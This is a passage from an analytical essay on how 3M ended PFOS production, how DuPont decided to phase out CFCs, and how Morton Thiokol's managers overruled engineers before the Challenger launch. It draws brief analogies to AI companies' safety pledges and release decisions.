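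She needed to find blood without PFOS using the same machine, to answer the objection that her equipment was contaminating the samples. If it was, every sample should contain PFOS. Blood from a Michigan study of 1969–71 did contain it. She then tested blood collected in the 1980s and 1990s in rural China, where few people used 3M's products, and some of it contained no PFOS. Swedish samples from 1957 and 1971 contained PFOS, but blood from before 3M invented the chemical did not.

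That summer Hansen came across a 1981 paper by 3M scientists on measuring fluorine in blood, which led her to Newmark. She went straight back to Bacon and told him that Newmark had known. Bacon asked her to type up her notes and, as she remembers it, not to email them. Bacon had reason to believe her results. Johnson had sent him a report in 1991 on a method for measuring PFOS in body fluids, and Bacon later testified that by the 1980s he had heard about Taves and Guy's discovery. He told ProPublica that he didn't remember the specifics of Hansen's account.

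Meanwhile, 3M had told the EPA in May 1998 that it had found PFOS in blood samples from around the country, but nobody had told Hansen about the notice. The company evidently trusted her results enough to report them to a regulator while her colleagues were still disputing them. 3M did not mention the animal studies from the 1970s in the notice.

In early 1999 Hansen presented her work to the chief executive, Livio DeSimone. By her account, the executives asked who had told her to do the research and whom she had informed, and DeSimone appeared to fall asleep. Bacon then told her that another scientist would lead the PFOS research. She could run only the experiments a supervisor requested, and she was not to ask what the results meant. 3M also reassigned several members of her team. These changes marginalized Hansen, and the executives' questions make retaliation plausible, though 3M has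 not given its side of the meeting. Johnson's recollections closely match hers, and her typed notes on Newmark later turned up in 3M's files.

Managers' reassurances affected Hansen for longer than her change of job did. They told her that factory workers had far more PFOS in their blood than the public and were healthy, so the public must be safe. Hansen specialized in detecting chemicals and did not feel able to challenge the company's medical director about their effects. But the health of adult workers is weak evidence about the risk to a fetus, and Hansen had seen data suggesting that mother rats passed PFOS to their pups. The argument also omitted the liver abnormalities in workers that executives had told Hodge about in 1979. Hansen moved to another division, stayed at 3M until 2022, and repeated for years that the chemicals were safe. She first looked up the research on their health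 effects in 2021.

Johnson told ProPublica that he had found PFOS in blood from the general public in the late 1970s and had tried to persuade several executives to stop making it. He called himself a "loyal soldier" who did not want to be fired. He also said he had hired the outside laboratory knowing that it would test ordinary blood and find PFOS. If so, Johnson, who had the standing to press the warning, passed it to a new employee without telling her what he knew, and then retired. Bacon and the others could treat her discovery as a beginner's mistake for months, which would have been harder to do with Johnson.

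### Rich Purdy's risk assessment

Purdy spent 19 years at 3M. His title was only "Environmental Specialist", but in 1998 the company assigned him to study the ecological effects of PFOS. This made him senior in expertise, though he had little power to order tests.

Purdy began with birds that live in remote places and eat almost nothing but fish. In *Occurrence of Perfluorooctane Sulfonate (PFOS) in Wildlife* (1998), he reported that Hansen's team had found PFOS in all five bald eagle nestlings it tested, at 30 to 77 parts per billion. Three of five albatross nestlings from Midway Island had none, and the other two had too little to measure. Purdy noted that the sample was small and asked for more testing.

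On December 3, 1998, he sent colleagues a rough calculation of what PFOS might be doing to sea mammals. Purdy's *Risk to the environment due to the presence of PFOS* (1998) starts with menhaden, the small fish that goes into most American fish meal, and works up the food chain:

1. Rats whose feed was about 16% fish meal had 0.09 milligrams of PFOS per kilogram of liver. An animal that ate only fish would therefore have about 0.56.
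2. The liver and blood hold nearly all the PFOS, and they make up only part of an animal, so its whole body would average 0.062 milligrams per kilogram.
3. Each further step up the food chain multiplies the concentration by about nine, which brings it back to 0.56.
4. A seal eating such prey for 77 months before giving birth would take in about 105 milligrams for each kilogram of its own weight.
5. In an experiment on rats, a total of 113 milligrams per kilogram before birth led to the death of 34% of the pups.

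The two doses were almost equal, so Purdy concluded that the risk was significant and that 3M should report it to the EPA. He acknowledged that he lacked the data to calculate the uncertainty, and that the average seal probably ate lower on the food chain, which made his figure a better fit for killer whales. He also mistakenly used the liver concentration for blood in the second step, even though he had just written that blood contains about a sixth as much. Correcting this lowers the seal's dose to about 41 milligrams per kilogram. But the EPA later put the lowest harmful dose in a two-generation rat study at a quarter of the daily dose Purdy used, which more than makes up for his mistake. His crude estimate was enough to justify the tests he wanted.

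3M's reporting committee decided that it had too little data to report to the EPA and, according to Purdy, made a proper analysis of fish meal a high priority. More than three months later, Georjean Adams, who managed product responsibility, asked what had happened to the analysis. Thomas DiPasquale, a company lawyer, replied in an email chain, Adams's *8e Follow up* (1999), that he wasn't sure anyone needed to confirm or refute the idea "within any particular time frame". He wrote that many theories were circulating and that this one should compete for resources within a comprehensive plan. A company can't investigate every theory, but this one predicted widespread harm and the next test was a chemical analysis of fish meal. Purdy called the plan a "stalling technique" and said that the company had received testing plans in 1983 and the early 1990s without authorizing any.

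Purdy resigned on March 28, two days after DiPasquale's message, and copied the letter to Charles Auer and Richard Hefter at the EPA. In the letter, *Rich Purdy's resignation*, Purdy (1999) called PFOS "the most insidious pollutant since PCB", a family of industrial chemicals that the United States had banned two decades earlier. He wrote that he had asked for seven months to hire consultants, and for nine months to get a sample of the chemical that the division had apparently had all along. He said that 3M's notice to the EPA mentioned PFOS in animals but left out the crucial fact that it was in eaglets living by remote lakes, and that the company had waited until January 1999 to start telling customers. He also said that managers had told staff not to put their thoughts about the chemicals in writing, in case a court later obtained them. Tobacco lawyers had shared that worry. He ended by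 calling it unethical to put "markets, legal defensibility and image over environmental safety".

The letter was less careful than the assessment. Purdy wrote that the probability of harm to sea mammals was "greater than 100%" and, in the worst case, above 100,000%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so he probably meant the ratio between the animals' exposure and a harmful dose. Managers who wanted to dismiss him could have cited this error.

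The managers who received Purdy's resignation tried to keep him. In FOX 9's *3M watchdog says he ‘agonized’ over PFAS chemicals in video deposition*, Mike Santoro, a 3M health and safety director, recalls telling colleagues to "try to satisfy his concerns". On April 21, 1999, David Sonstegard, one of those managers, wrote to Purdy's wife, who opposed her husband's return, that 3M was "very happy" Purdy had decided to stay. He said the company had given Purdy more information about its research and "a broader perspective of the company's plan". He admitted that the plan wasn't perfect and promised Purdy many chances to contribute.

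This was a much more decent response than a lawsuit, and Purdy may have needed the extra information. But Sonstegard's letter was messaging, because it gave no date for any test and did not promise to report Purdy's assessment. Persuading a critic to stay can help a company fix a problem, and it can also turn a public protest back into an internal disagreement. 3M could only partly achieve the second, because the EPA already had Purdy's letter.

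Purdy told Mother Jones that when he raised his concerns in 1998, managers would "just kind of hear me out". Mother Jones' *Coming Clean* reported in September 2001 that he had resigned "last year", which puts his departure in 2000, while FOX 9 says only that he retired in the early 2000s.

### The announcement of May 2000

In June 1999, eleven weeks after Purdy's letter, 3M and the EPA agreed that the company would audit its own compliance with the Toxic Substances Control Act. The Star Tribune links the agreement to Purdy. His letter probably helped bring it about, although 3M had been disclosing other violations since February 1998 and the audit covered far more than PFOS. In late March and early April 2000, the EPA asked for every unpublished study of these chemicals that it had not yet seen. According to the EPA's *Consent Agreement and Final Order* (2006), 3M handed over more than 600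 studies in April and May.

On May 16, 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals, mostly by the end of the year. 3M (2000) put the affected products at about 2% of its nearly $16 billion in annual sales. Charles Reich, an executive vice president, said the products were safe and the decision reflected "principles of responsible environmental management". Another executive called the discovery of PFOS in blood banks a "complete surprise", but if Newmark and Johnson are right, it was not a surprise to the company. The medical director told the *New York Times* that the chemical posed no health problem and never would.

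The EPA disagreed. That day, Auer (2000) told foreign governments in *Phaseout of PFOS* that PFOS combined persistence, accumulation in the body and toxicity "to an extraordinary degree". In the two-generation rat study, the higher doses had killed all the first-generation offspring, and a lower dose had killed many in the second. The EPA did not think consumer products posed an imminent danger and had not yet reviewed much of what 3M had sent, but Auer wrote that continued production was unacceptable because of the possible long-term harm. The agency's head, Carol Browner, publicly gave 3M "great credit for identifying this problem and coming forward voluntarily".

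### Why 3M stopped

Higgins (2003), in *3M and the Withdrawal of PFOS*, defends the company's account. He argues that the EPA could not have forced 3M to stop making PFOS, because banning an existing chemical required proving it posed an unreasonable risk. The agency had spent ten years and compiled 45,000 pages to justify banning asbestos, and a court still struck the ban down. Higgins also considers lawsuits a minor worry, since PFOS harmed animals only at doses far above people's exposure. He concludes that 3M acted mainly out of environmental responsibility and concern for its reputation.

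Higgins was right about the EPA's powers. Auer wrote that regulation would have been "difficult and time consuming at best", and the EPA did not restrict new uses of PFOS until March 2002. But Higgins wrote before 3M's internal papers came out, and he took its 1998 notice as a sign of unusual openness. The papers show that a company committee had decided twenty years earlier not to notify the EPA, and that the 1998 notice left out important evidence. If environmental responsibility was the main reason, it is hard to explain why the company waited so long.

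Internal evidence alone doesn't explain the decision either. By 1979 people at 3M knew that PFOS was toxic to animals and had evidence that it was in the public's blood, but the company still increased production. Hansen's careful measurements and the new rat study made the case much stronger, but the EPA now had much of this evidence too. It had received the blood results, then Purdy's letter, then hundreds of studies. The agency could not easily ban PFOS, but it could publicly describe the chemical in the terms it used for PCBs, which might alarm customers and attract lawsuits. 3M said in its press release that the decision "anticipates increasing attention" to how companies manage such materials.

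I think regulatory pressure was the immediate cause of the phase-out, and that Hansen, Purdy and the scientists who ran the animal studies gave the EPA most of what it needed to apply that pressure. It also helped that 3M could afford to lose these products, as DuPont could afford to lose CFCs. The phase-out came roughly three years after Hansen's first tests and 22 years after the committee's 1978 decision.

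Average levels of PFOS in people's blood have since fallen. But Purdy had warned that the replacements under consideration were just as persistent, and the one 3M chose in 2002, PFBS, also stays in the environment indefinitely.

### Penalties, settlements and the exit from PFAS

In 2006, 3M paid the EPA $1,521,983 to settle 244 alleged violations it had disclosed through the audit, mostly studies it had not reported on time. It did not admit breaking the law, and the EPA had not independently reviewed most of the studies. According to the Star Tribune, only about $222,000 of the penalty was for 34 violations that the EPA had linked to PFAS by 2001. One involved a manager who had overruled a scientific committee's 1998 decision to disclose that the chemicals were building up in people outside the company.

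Lawsuits cost 3M far more. Minnesota sued in December 2010 over pollution of its water and other natural resources, and the company settled for $850 million on February 20, 2018, as jury selection was starting, without admitting fault. Insurance Journal (2018) quotes 3M as saying "we have never believed there is a PFC-related health problem", using an older name for these chemicals. The state's attorney general then released thousands of internal documents, including Purdy's letter. In 2024 the EPA said that PFOS was likely to cause cancer and that no level was safe. 3M also agreed to pay up to $12.5 billion to cities and towns with polluted water. In November 2026 it committed another $7.35 billion to settle injury claims, as BNN Bloomberg's *3M commits US$7.35 billion to settle ‘forever chemicals’-related claims* (2026) reports.

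In December 2022, with lawsuits mounting, 3M (2022) promised to stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025 and to "work to discontinue" using them in its products by the same date. It stopped making them on schedule, although it still had leftover stock, according to Star Tribune's *3M ends PFAS manufacturing on schedule* (2026). The second promise was weaker, and that work is unfinished. *3M promised to phase out PFAS by the end of 2025* (2026), by the environmental nonprofit ChemSec, found that 3M had removed PFAS from almost 7,000 products, mostly abrasives and tapes, but that about 14,000 still contained them. 3M's *Information and related resources* says that some of these use other companies' parts, such as batteries and circuit boards, for which the company is still seeking substitutes. 3M declined to tell ChemSec what it was doing about the remaining products.

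## DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs

On March 4, 1988, the chairman of DuPont, the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refused to stop making them. An international panel then reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the Northern Hemisphere, and Mack McFarland, a DuPont scientist who had served on the panel, recommended all but ending production. On March 24, the company said it would stop making CFCs. DuPont had reversed itself in twenty days, while 3M announced the end of PFOS about three years after Kris Hansen's first blood tests. But DuPont had resisted regulation for more than a decade before that month, and had spent the previous two years preparing to sell replacements.

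### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs, which DuPont sold as Freon, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They were cheap and didn't poison people, so manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow foam insulation and clean electronics. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

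CFCs are dangerous because they are so stable. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs anyone had ever released were still in the air. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where they would end up. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light knocks chlorine atoms off them. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

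1. A chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms in an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂).
2. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom. The two oxygen atoms pair up and set the chlorine free (ClO + O → Cl + O₂).

The chlorine can then repeat the process, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it causes more skin cancer and more damage to crops and marine life.

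### The 1975 pledge

DuPont officials argued that regulators could safely wait two or three years for more research, which the industry would help pay for. They pledged to stop producing CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". They didn't say how large a threat would be significant, and they left DuPont to judge whether the research was credible.

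Manufacturers that bought CFCs for aerosols began to drop them before the government required it. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would remove CFCs from its aerosols, and other large companies followed. In 1978 federal agencies banned most of the remaining aerosol uses. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market and had more factory capacity than they needed. Adjusted for inflation, CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade. European producers went on selling CFCs for aerosols, and DuPont concluded that a public scare had cost it heavily.

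In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences predicted that continued use of CFCs would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone layer. *DuPont's Disgraceful Deeds* (Doyle, 1991), a critical history, quotes the company's reply: "No ozone depletion has ever been detected." That was true, but CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, so waiting to detect the damage would have made much more of it unavoidable.

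DuPont had begun looking for substitutes in the mid-1970s and was spending $3 million to $4 million a year on them by the end of the decade. According to a Harvard Business School case study that Doyle cites, it spent "practically nothing" from 1981 to 1985 because it no longer expected new regulation under the Reagan administration and every substitute cost more than CFCs. Doyle adds that scientific concern had not really diminished. That is hard to reconcile with the Academy's forecasts, which fell to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and soon afterward to between 2% and 4%.

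### McFarland's first recommendation

McFarland joined DuPont in 1983. He told a congressional committee that he had previously done research at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration on the processes that control ozone (McFarland 2007). Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) identifies him as DuPont's principal science adviser on CFCs, so his expertise made him a senior insider.

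In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. No model had predicted it, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs or natural causes were to blame. Meanwhile, sales of CFCs for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost aerosol sales, and production was rising again. In June 1986 McFarland and Joe Steed, the Freon division's environmental manager, used standard atmospheric models to estimate how continued growth in production would affect the ozone layer. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They concluded that producers should hold output at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

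That September DuPont publicly supported an international limit on CFC emissions. Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division, still saw no immediate danger at current levels, but he wrote that substitutes could be on the market in roughly five years "if the necessary incentives were provided". This admission was valuable because regulators couldn't easily set a deadline without knowing whether industry could meet it. Falkner (2005) argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that companies' control of substitute technology set the limits of what governments could do.

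In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol. According to a later summary by the Clinton White House, the treaty froze CFC production at 1986 levels and required a 50% cut by 1998.

### Three weeks in March 1988

Three US senators asked DuPont in February 1988 to stop making CFCs altogether. Greenpeace (1997) quotes the reply that Richard Heckert, the chairman, sent on March 4. Heckert wrote that DuPont stood by its 1975 commitment, but that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". (Doyle dates this statement to February. A chronology, *Additional Dates of Interest*, agrees with Greenpeace that the refusal came in March.)

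On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, which NASA had organized, released a summary of its findings. More than 100 scientists from 12 countries had taken part in the study, and they had reanalyzed nearly all the available measurements instead of relying on published papers. They found that between 1969 and 1986 ozone had fallen by 1.7% to 3.0% over a band that includes most of the United States and Europe. In winter the loss was 2.3% to 6.2%, while most models had predicted 0.8% to 2.0%. Over Antarctica more than half the ozone was disappearing each spring, and the panel held man-made chlorine primarily responsible. For the north, it said only that CFCs and other gases might explain all or part of the loss.

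Satellite data had seemed to show ozone falling by about 1% a year worldwide, but the panel traced most of that apparent decline to a worn instrument part, so it could not easily be called alarmist. Its own figures still contradicted DuPont, which in 1986 had cited measurements showing "no persistent change" in global ozone over 20 years. Neil Harris, who analyzed the ground-station data as Rowland's doctoral student, explained in the interview *Neil Harris* (Brysse, 2009) that earlier researchers had missed the trend because their yearly averages gave little weight to the winter months, when the losses were greatest.

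The panel's report lists McFarland and Rowland as members, and Maxwell and Briscoe say McFarland was the only member from industry. Harris recalled that McFarland's questions at the meetings on ozone trends helped the group make progress. McFarland had therefore watched other experts look for flaws in the analysis, and could tell DuPont's managers how well it had held up. Heckert sent his refusal while McFarland was still on the panel. McFarland may have been keeping the panel's results confidential until they were public, or Heckert may not have asked him.

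After the summary came out, McFarland and Steed told the head of the Freon division that the ozone layer would recover only if CFC production stopped almost entirely. Maxwell and Briscoe write that senior management accepted this in less than a week. In a policy statement dated March 24, nine days after the panel's release, DuPont said it would stop making "fully halogenated" CFCs, which contain no hydrogen and survive long enough to reach the stratosphere. At first it tied the end of production to the arrival of substitutes, and by August it was aiming for 2000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*.

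DuPont's decision was a real change and went further than any rule then required. The Montreal Protocol required only a 50% cut. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reports that the head of the EPA first said in September that countries must go beyond it.

### Why DuPont agreed

DuPont's executives said they had simply followed the science. Dwight Bedsole, a company official, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. That could be true, but it proves little, because managers had understood the commercial case for substitutes since 1986.

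DuPont had good commercial reasons to support restrictions on CFCs. The two most widely used CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, and DuPont had to give its large customers steep discounts. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the substitutes were expected to sell for five to ten times as much (Doyle says three to five). They were also harder to make, so fewer companies could compete. But nobody would pay the higher price while the old chemicals were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs, and the restrictions had to cover its European rivals. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, DuPont manager Michael Parr explains that chemical companies earn their profits when a product is new and again when it is being withdrawn.

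The Montreal Protocol provided those restrictions. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) asks why the company did not act in the early 1970s. Part of the answer is that it then had no tested substitute and no treaty to bind its competitors. ICI, a rival, thought the 1988 announcement was hardly news, since everyone could see that CFCs would eventually be phased out.

Profit and the treaty don't explain the timing, because both were already in place when Heckert refused on March 4. DuPont had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry" reported that replacements for key uses were at least five years away and that toxicity tests on HFC-134a, the leading candidate for refrigerators, were unfinished. The new facts that month were the panel's findings and the recommendation from McFarland and Steed. DuPont's managers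 knew the findings also made stricter regulation likely. The vice president for external affairs argued that if DuPont hesitated, another producer would quit first and take the credit.

The effect of the 1975 pledge is harder to isolate. In 13 years it had stopped nothing, because DuPont could always say that the evidence fell short, a weakness that some AI companies' safety pledges share. But Heckert had repeated the pledge in writing eleven days before the panel reported, and had based his refusal on the state of the science. After March 15 he would have had to explain to three senators why a panel that included DuPont's own expert wasn't credible. The pledge probably made delay more embarrassing, though the company may never have decided that the evidence met the pledge's condition. In 1990 Ed Woolard, the new chief executive, said that nobody had proved CFCs harmed ozone, but that there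 was "a fairly good probability, and we have to deal with that".

Fear of lawsuits is the explanation with the least evidence. Doyle shows that DuPont fought hard to limit its liability in other environmental disputes, and by 1991 the EPA was predicting 200,000 extra skin-cancer deaths in the United States over 50 years. But a patient could hardly prove which company's CFCs had caused a particular tumor, and accounts of the March decision don't mention lawsuits.

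Most plausibly, the treaty and the expected profits made a phase-out acceptable to DuPont, and the panel and the company's own scientists persuaded it to commit to one that month. DuPont took McFarland's advice seriously because he was a recognized ozone researcher when he was hired, was allowed to work openly with outside scientists, and had easy access to the head of the division, all advantages that Hansen lacked at 3M.

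His advice was also cheap to follow. The Los Angeles Times put the CFC market at $2.7 billion a year. If DuPont's share of that market was close to its quarter of world capacity, its CFC sales were about $700 million, or roughly 2% of company sales of just over $30 billion. This estimate is rough, but even half the market would have been less than 5% of company sales. PFOS and related chemicals made up a similar share of 3M's sales. DuPont's customers could afford the change too, because CFCs accounted for little of a refrigerator's price and a gradual phase-out let customers keep using the equipment they had.

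### The phase-out

DuPont then resisted attempts to make it stop sooner. In 1989 it opposed a Senate measure for a faster phase-out and urged its Freon customers to do the same. In January 1990 it testified that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. That June, governments meeting in London agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In 1991 DuPont blocked a shareholder resolution calling for a 1995 deadline.

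In October 1991, after United Nations scientists reported that ozone was thinning faster than expected, DuPont adopted 1996 as its own target, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). Its executives now encouraged the EPA to speed up as well. President George H. W. Bush soon set the end of 1995 as the deadline for American production. That deadline fell less than eight years after DuPont's announcement, but about twenty years after its pledge.

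The new business made less money than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies, which bought its most profitable CFC, switched to water-based cleaning or no longer needed to clean circuit boards. Congress taxed the windfall from rising CFC prices and restricted HCFCs, a group of substitutes that still did some damage to ozone. HFC-134a does not harm the ozone layer, but it is a powerful greenhouse gas, and two decades later DuPont was supporting a phase-out of HFCs too. McFarland was still with the company in 2007, as global environmental manager of its fluorochemicals business.

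## Morton Thiokol and the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol made the solid-fuel boosters for NASA's space shuttle. Its engineers recommended against launching *Challenger* on the morning of January 28, 1986, because cold might stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. The night before the launch, the company's managers took about half an hour to overrule them. NASA launched, a booster joint leaked, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven crew members.

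Two of the people who objected became famous for it. Allan McDonald directed the booster motor project and was the company's senior representative at the launch site. Roger Boisjoly was only a staff engineer, but his expertise gave him senior standing. He was one of the company's main experts on the seals and could write directly to the vice president of engineering.

### The joint and the cold

Each booster motor had four segments. At each joint, the rim of one segment fitted into a slot in the next, and 177 pins held the two together. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to keep the burning gas inside. The second ring was meant to hold if the first leaked.

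When the motor ignited, the pressure bent the metal and widened the gap behind the rings by about 0.04 inches, according to Boisjoly's *Ethical Decisions*. The squeezed rubber had to spring back fast enough to keep touching the metal. Boisjoly estimated the second ring would probably work as a backup for the first 0.17 seconds and probably would not after 0.33 seconds. Cold rubber is harder and springs back more slowly. He compared sealing the gap with it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. A cold first ring might therefore seal too late for the second to help.

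In January 1985 Boisjoly inspected the boosters from the coldest launch up to that time, when the O-rings were at about 53°F. Hot gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and left long arcs of black grease. In *Pre-Disaster Background*, Boisjoly writes that he blamed the cold, and that NASA managers made him soften this for the senior review boards. In March his colleagues squeezed a ring between two plates, then moved the plates 0.03 inches apart. At 100°F the ring kept touching both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. Ignition takes 0.6 seconds, so the test raised doubts about the second ring even in mild weather. Boisjoly says his managers thought the results too sensitive to release, and NASA did not see them until July.

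### The memo and the task force

The damage was worse on the boosters from an April 1985 flight. Gas had burned through the first ring in a joint near the nozzle and eaten into the second. On July 31 Boisjoly wrote in a memo to Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, that if this happened in a joint between segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. The result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order--loss of human life". He asked for a full-time team with the authority to fix the joint, because an unofficial team set up twelve days earlier had practically ceased to exist. In the memo, he did not mention cold or ask NASA to stop flying.

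The company did respond. An official team met on August 15, and Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on the seals four days later. The company had already ordered steel for a redesigned joint. But by October Boisjoly was complaining that six to eight people had to approve each purchase and that the laboratory was still waiting for a basic instrument. The team asked for three specialist engineers and four to six technicians. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the booster program, told the members to follow each task through the company themselves.

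Kilminster later told Congress that about 40 people had devoted substantial time to the problem. That is compatible with Boisjoly's complaint, since those people had other duties and were not a full-time team. Thiokol had accepted that the joint needed fixing but had not treated the work as urgent, and shuttle flights continued.

### The teleconference

On January 27 the overnight forecast was 18°F, and the engineers calculated that the O-rings would be at 27 to 29°F at launch. McDonald, at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, asked his colleagues in Utah to recommend a safe temperature. He wanted engineers, not program managers, to make the decision. The engineers had less than an hour to prepare 14 charts. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, from the official inquiry by the Rogers Commission, contains sworn testimony from most of the people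 involved.

The main call began at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time and connected Utah, Kennedy and NASA's Marshall center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Boisjoly explained his fear that cold would make the O-rings seal more slowly. When NASA asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Lund then presented the recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, asked Kilminster for his view, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch either.

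George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy considered the data inconclusive. He argued that NASA had flown 24 times without a temperature rule for the joint, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. He acknowledged saying something like NASA might be unable to launch until April under such a rule. This was an exaggeration, because the coldest of the 24 earlier flights, which included winter launches, was at 53°F, so all of them would have satisfied a 53°F rule.

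Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the Utah group muted its line for about thirty minutes. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, reviewed the evidence again, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of the blackened grease. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recalls that Thompson gave up when he saw the look in Mason's eyes, and that Boisjoly himself got cold stares. Mason then polled only the four managers. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund voted with the others to launch.

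When the call resumed, Kilminster read out the company's reasons for supporting the launch. He said the data did not prove that cold caused leaks, a ring could lose three times as much rubber as on the worst cold flight and still seal, and the second ring would seal if the first did not. He also acknowledged that colder rings would be harder and slower to seat, and that more gas might get past them. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up. Boisjoly, who also stayed silent, testified that he had already made his case and accepted management's right to decide.

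NASA asked for the recommendation in writing. McDonald refused to sign it, so Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature and that Kilminster normally signed such papers. McDonald kept arguing with the NASA managers at Kennedy. He told them he did not believe Thiokol had qualified the whole motor even down to 40°F, and that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. He also raised the ice on the launch pad and the rough seas facing the recovery ships. They told him these matters were not his concern and that they would pass them on as advice.

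Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, testified that he had decided not to take the dispute about the O-rings to the next level of management. Late that night he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, and discussed the recovery ships without mentioning the O-rings. The launch director, the head of space flight and Aldrich all said afterward that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. McDonald could have gone to Aldrich directly, but he told Congress that unwritten protocol discouraged this and that he had assumed Reinartz would report the matter.

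### The reversed burden of proof

Before a launch, contractors normally had to show NASA that their equipment was ready. Lund testified that NASA's questions on January 27 reversed this: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". His team could not, so he agreed to the launch. He said he recognized the reversal only days later.

Thiokol had no flight experience below 53°F and hardly any tests of how cold O-rings behaved in a moving joint. This lack of data was a reason to wait if the company had to prove the launch safe, but it left the engineers unable to make their case if they had to prove it unsafe. Boisjoly argues that once Mulloy had called the data inconclusive, NASA should have stopped the launch under its own practice.

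The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that even with perfect knowledge, the engineers could not have met the new standard of proving that the seals would fail. The two boosters had six joints between segments, and five of them held, so such a proof would have been wrong about most of the seals. Warnings about rare disasters usually have this problem, which makes it important whether the people warning must prove danger or the people who want to proceed must prove safety. AI companies face the same choice when they release a model.

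Hardy's promise not to launch against the contractor's advice was a safeguard only as long as Thiokol held its position, and his remark that he was appalled by the company's recommendation made that position harder to hold.

### Whether the charts made the case

Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his work on displaying data, argued in his book *Visual Explanations* that the engineers were right but had presented their evidence badly. NASA's strongest objection was that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. The engineers' table of O-ring temperatures covered that flight, the one at 53°F and four ground tests. Both flights had leaks, but none of the ground tests did, even though they were colder, at 47 to 52°F. Someone who saw only this table could reasonably conclude that temperature didn't matter.

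Tufte plotted damage against temperature for all the earlier flights, including the ones without damage. The Rogers Commission had already made a similar comparison. The O-rings showed damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design* claims that if the engineers had sent Tufte's chart, it "would have saved the astronauts".

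Boisjoly and the philosopher Wade Robison, with two co-authors, wrote a reply that also exists as a lecture, the Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation*. They point out that the engineers had asked for the data needed to explain the 1985 leak and had not received it. The engineers had also warned managers and NASA that continued flights could end in catastrophe. Boisjoly adds that the ground tests were misleading, because workers had repaired holes in the protective putty beforehand. Managers also cited a 30°F test in which no gas leaked, but it used a solid metal block, so the gap never opened as it would in a real joint.

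Tufte was right that the undamaged flights belonged on the chart, and including them would have answered Mulloy's claim that he saw no link with temperature. But a better chart probably would not have stopped the launch. The managers had understood the recommendation, and everyone on Thiokol's side had supported it until NASA objected. They withdrew it because they could not prove that the seals would fail. A trend across flights at 53°F or warmer would not have proved that the seals would fail at 29°F.

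### Normalization of deviance

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". Ed Garrison, who ran the company's aerospace business, rejected this. He said the four managers had told him they felt no pressure. He also said a failed flight would cost the company far more than a delay, but this point is weaker than it sounds, because managers who think a failure unlikely may worry more about a customer who is angry with them on the telephone.

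The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She later said that the press and the Commission had portrayed "amorally calculating managers" who broke rules to stay on schedule, whereas she found "mistake, not misconduct". Her main example is NASA's formal waivers. After the April 1985 damage, Mulloy made the O-ring problem a launch constraint, which meant that the project had to resolve or formally waive it before each flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that the actions she had mistaken for violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules".

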